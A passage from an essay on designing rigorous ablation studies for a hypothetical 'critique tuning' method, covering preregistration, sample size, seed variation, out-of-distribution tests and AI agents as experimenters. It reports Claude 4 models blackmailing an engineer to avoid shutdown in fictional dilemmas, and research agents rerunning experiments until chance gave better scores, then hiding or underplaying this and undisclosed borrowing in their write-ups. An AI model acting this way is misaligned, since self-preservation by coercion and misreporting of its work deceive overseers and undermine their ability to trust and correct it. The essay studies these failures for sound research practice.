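| Accuracy of critique tuning when users are right | no loss | loss | no loss |

No two columns are the same, so the developer can use the results to tell the explanations apart. If two causes both contribute, the developer should see a mixed result, such as half the gain remaining after the swap.

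It is easy to run a test that cannot tell competing explanations apart. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three reasons why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, training for other abilities might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They favoured the third explanation, partly because behaviour improved during a further round of reinforcement learning. But that round used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it could hardly show whether training for other abilities had caused the misbehaviour.

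The developer should write down the predictions and the rule for judging them before any run. For example, the rule might be that the checking explanation fails if more than half the gain remains after the swap. Vaid did this for all 17 experiments, with written protocols that fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and the expected range for each result. Later changes were recorded with a date and a reason. Language models that did not know each agent's condition then checked the suspected cheats. This check mattered because 22% of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged in the first experiment were not cheats. Vaid revised the detector, and almost every flag in the next six experiments was correct.

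Preregistration of this kind makes it harder to choose the analysis after seeing the results. But Vaid kept the protocols in the project's own files and plans to release them with the published article, so until then readers have to trust the dates. Preregistering a comparison also doesn't increase its statistical power. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, and Vaid says the design had little power to detect such a difference.

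The developer tries eight learning rates for every condition and compares them on questions that aren't in the final test. If the best rate is the highest or lowest tried, the developer extends the range. All conditions use the same number of examples, because the claim is that the model learns more from each example when it trains on critiques. But if the critiques make the examples 60% longer, critique tuning also trains on 60% more text. The developer adds a fifth condition, SFT with 60% more training, to check whether the extra text matters.

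### How many questions and seeds the study needs

A sample-size formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of test questions needed to compare two models:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference the study should be able to detect. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The term $\omega^2$ is how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. The other two terms are the random variation in each model's answers, and they shrink as $K$, the number of answers per question, grows.

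With one answer per question, the bracket is just the variance of the difference in score on a question. Suppose that on 25% of the questions one model is right and the other wrong, and the developer wants to detect a gap of 5 points. The variance is $0.25 - 0.05^2 = 0.2475$, so

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.2475}{0.05^2} \approx 780$$

A gap of 2 points would need about 4,900 questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, likewise warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions could detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The usual error bars are unreliable on very small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them below a few hundred questions.

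The formula leaves out variation between training seeds. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 2 points. Detecting a 5-point gap requires a total standard error of at most $5/2.8$, or 1.8 points. With one seed per method, seed variation alone contributes $2\sqrt{2}$, or 2.8 points, so no number of questions would be enough. With five seeds per method, it contributes $2\sqrt{2/5}$, or 1.3 points. That leaves about 1.3 points for the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, which requires roughly 1,560 questions. Fewer may be enough, because averaging five models' answers also removes some of the noise on each question.

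Studies that are too small also distort the results that reach significance. If the true gain is 2 points and only gains above 5 count as significant, every significant result overstates the gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues on this problem in language research.

The developer repeats everything on three model families, such as Qwen, Llama and OLMo, so the three predictions require nine tests. If the tests were independent and no effect existed, the chance of at least one false alarm at a 5% threshold would be $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%, so the developer needs a stricter threshold for each test. evalci's developers applied such a correction to a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

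Five conditions, three families and five seeds make 75 full runs, and tuning adds another 120. If rankings settle as early as they did for DPO, the developer can stop the tuning runs after 30% of training, which brings the total to about 111 full runs, compared with two for the original claim.

### Testing outside the training distribution

All these runs could still test the model on questions much like its training examples, which can give misleading results. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented dilemmas similar to those in their test, with example answers that resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the model's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data. Yet training on these test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate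 automated audits.

In the next dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like data, and the model also did better in the audits. Someone who looked only at the test would have rated the two datasets equally good.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching reasons often works better than showing the right actions alone. Their ablation of the advice dataset, in which Claude had revised both the prompts and the answers, supports this only in part. Skipping the prompt revision raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error, while skipping the answer revision raised it to 19%. The revised answers are clearly needed, but revising an answer to fit Anthropic's written principles may also make it longer, clearer or more careful. A control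 in which Claude revises the answers for style alone would show how much the principles add.

For critique tuning, the developer could train on history and geography and test on medicine and programming. The developer could also test on conversations in which the user accepts the right answer at first and objects later. A model that has learned to check claims should do better on both tests.

### Null results, small models and cost

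To refute a claim, a study has to exclude every effect large enough to matter. If the developer's study finds a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 2, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 5. That rules out the claimed gain of 8 points but not a useful gain of 4.

Kaplan describes how to make a finding of no effect informative. Researchers first compare two samples of answers from the same model, where the difference should be zero. They then create changes of known strength to see which ones the test detects, as Kaplan did by varying the share of harmful medical advice in the training data from none to all. When the test detects nothing, they report how large a change it could have missed. The developer of critique tuning could add a model trained on thousands of direct examples of resisting users' mistakes. If the test barely detects that model's improvement, it cannot be used to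 show that critiques are useless.

How a model is run can also hide an effect. In Kaplan's experiments, a Qwen model that reasoned before answering seemed unharmed even when three quarters of its training data were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Even then, averaging can hide a change. In a preliminary run, an overall score for seven traits did not move, although two of them had clearly shifted.

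The 111 runs are practical on small models, but the results may not transfer to larger ones. Toxic neurons explained eight times as much of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium as in Llama-3.1-8B. Kaplan also cites work by Chua and colleagues in which harmful fine-tuning had much weaker effects on an 8-billion-parameter model than on a 32-billion-parameter one. A developer can run the full design at two or three small sizes, check whether the effect grows or shrinks with size, and repeat only the most informative comparison on a large model. For critique tuning, that comparison is between real and swapped critiques.

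Some methods are too expensive to ablate. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that ablations can be impractical, and call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Reading a model's errors or testing it on unusual inputs can also reveal what it has learned. For example, reading fifty of a critique-tuned model's answers to users who were right might show that it habitually contradicts people, before anyone trains a second model.

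### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents can now write the code for an ablation study, launch the runs and draft the paper, which removes much of the labour that made thorough ablations rare. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that does all of this by itself. One of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions.

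Agents also reproduce the faults of human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

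Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Both write-ups gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that did little. Newer models had the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, apparently from its training data, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 presented as its main innovation a change that contributed little to the score.

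Fixing the plan in advance matters more when agents do the work, because an agent that can run a hundred experiments overnight can also search the results for a lucky one. The developer of critique tuning could let agents carry out the 111 runs, provided the protocol already lists each run and a log the agents cannot edit records every run they start.
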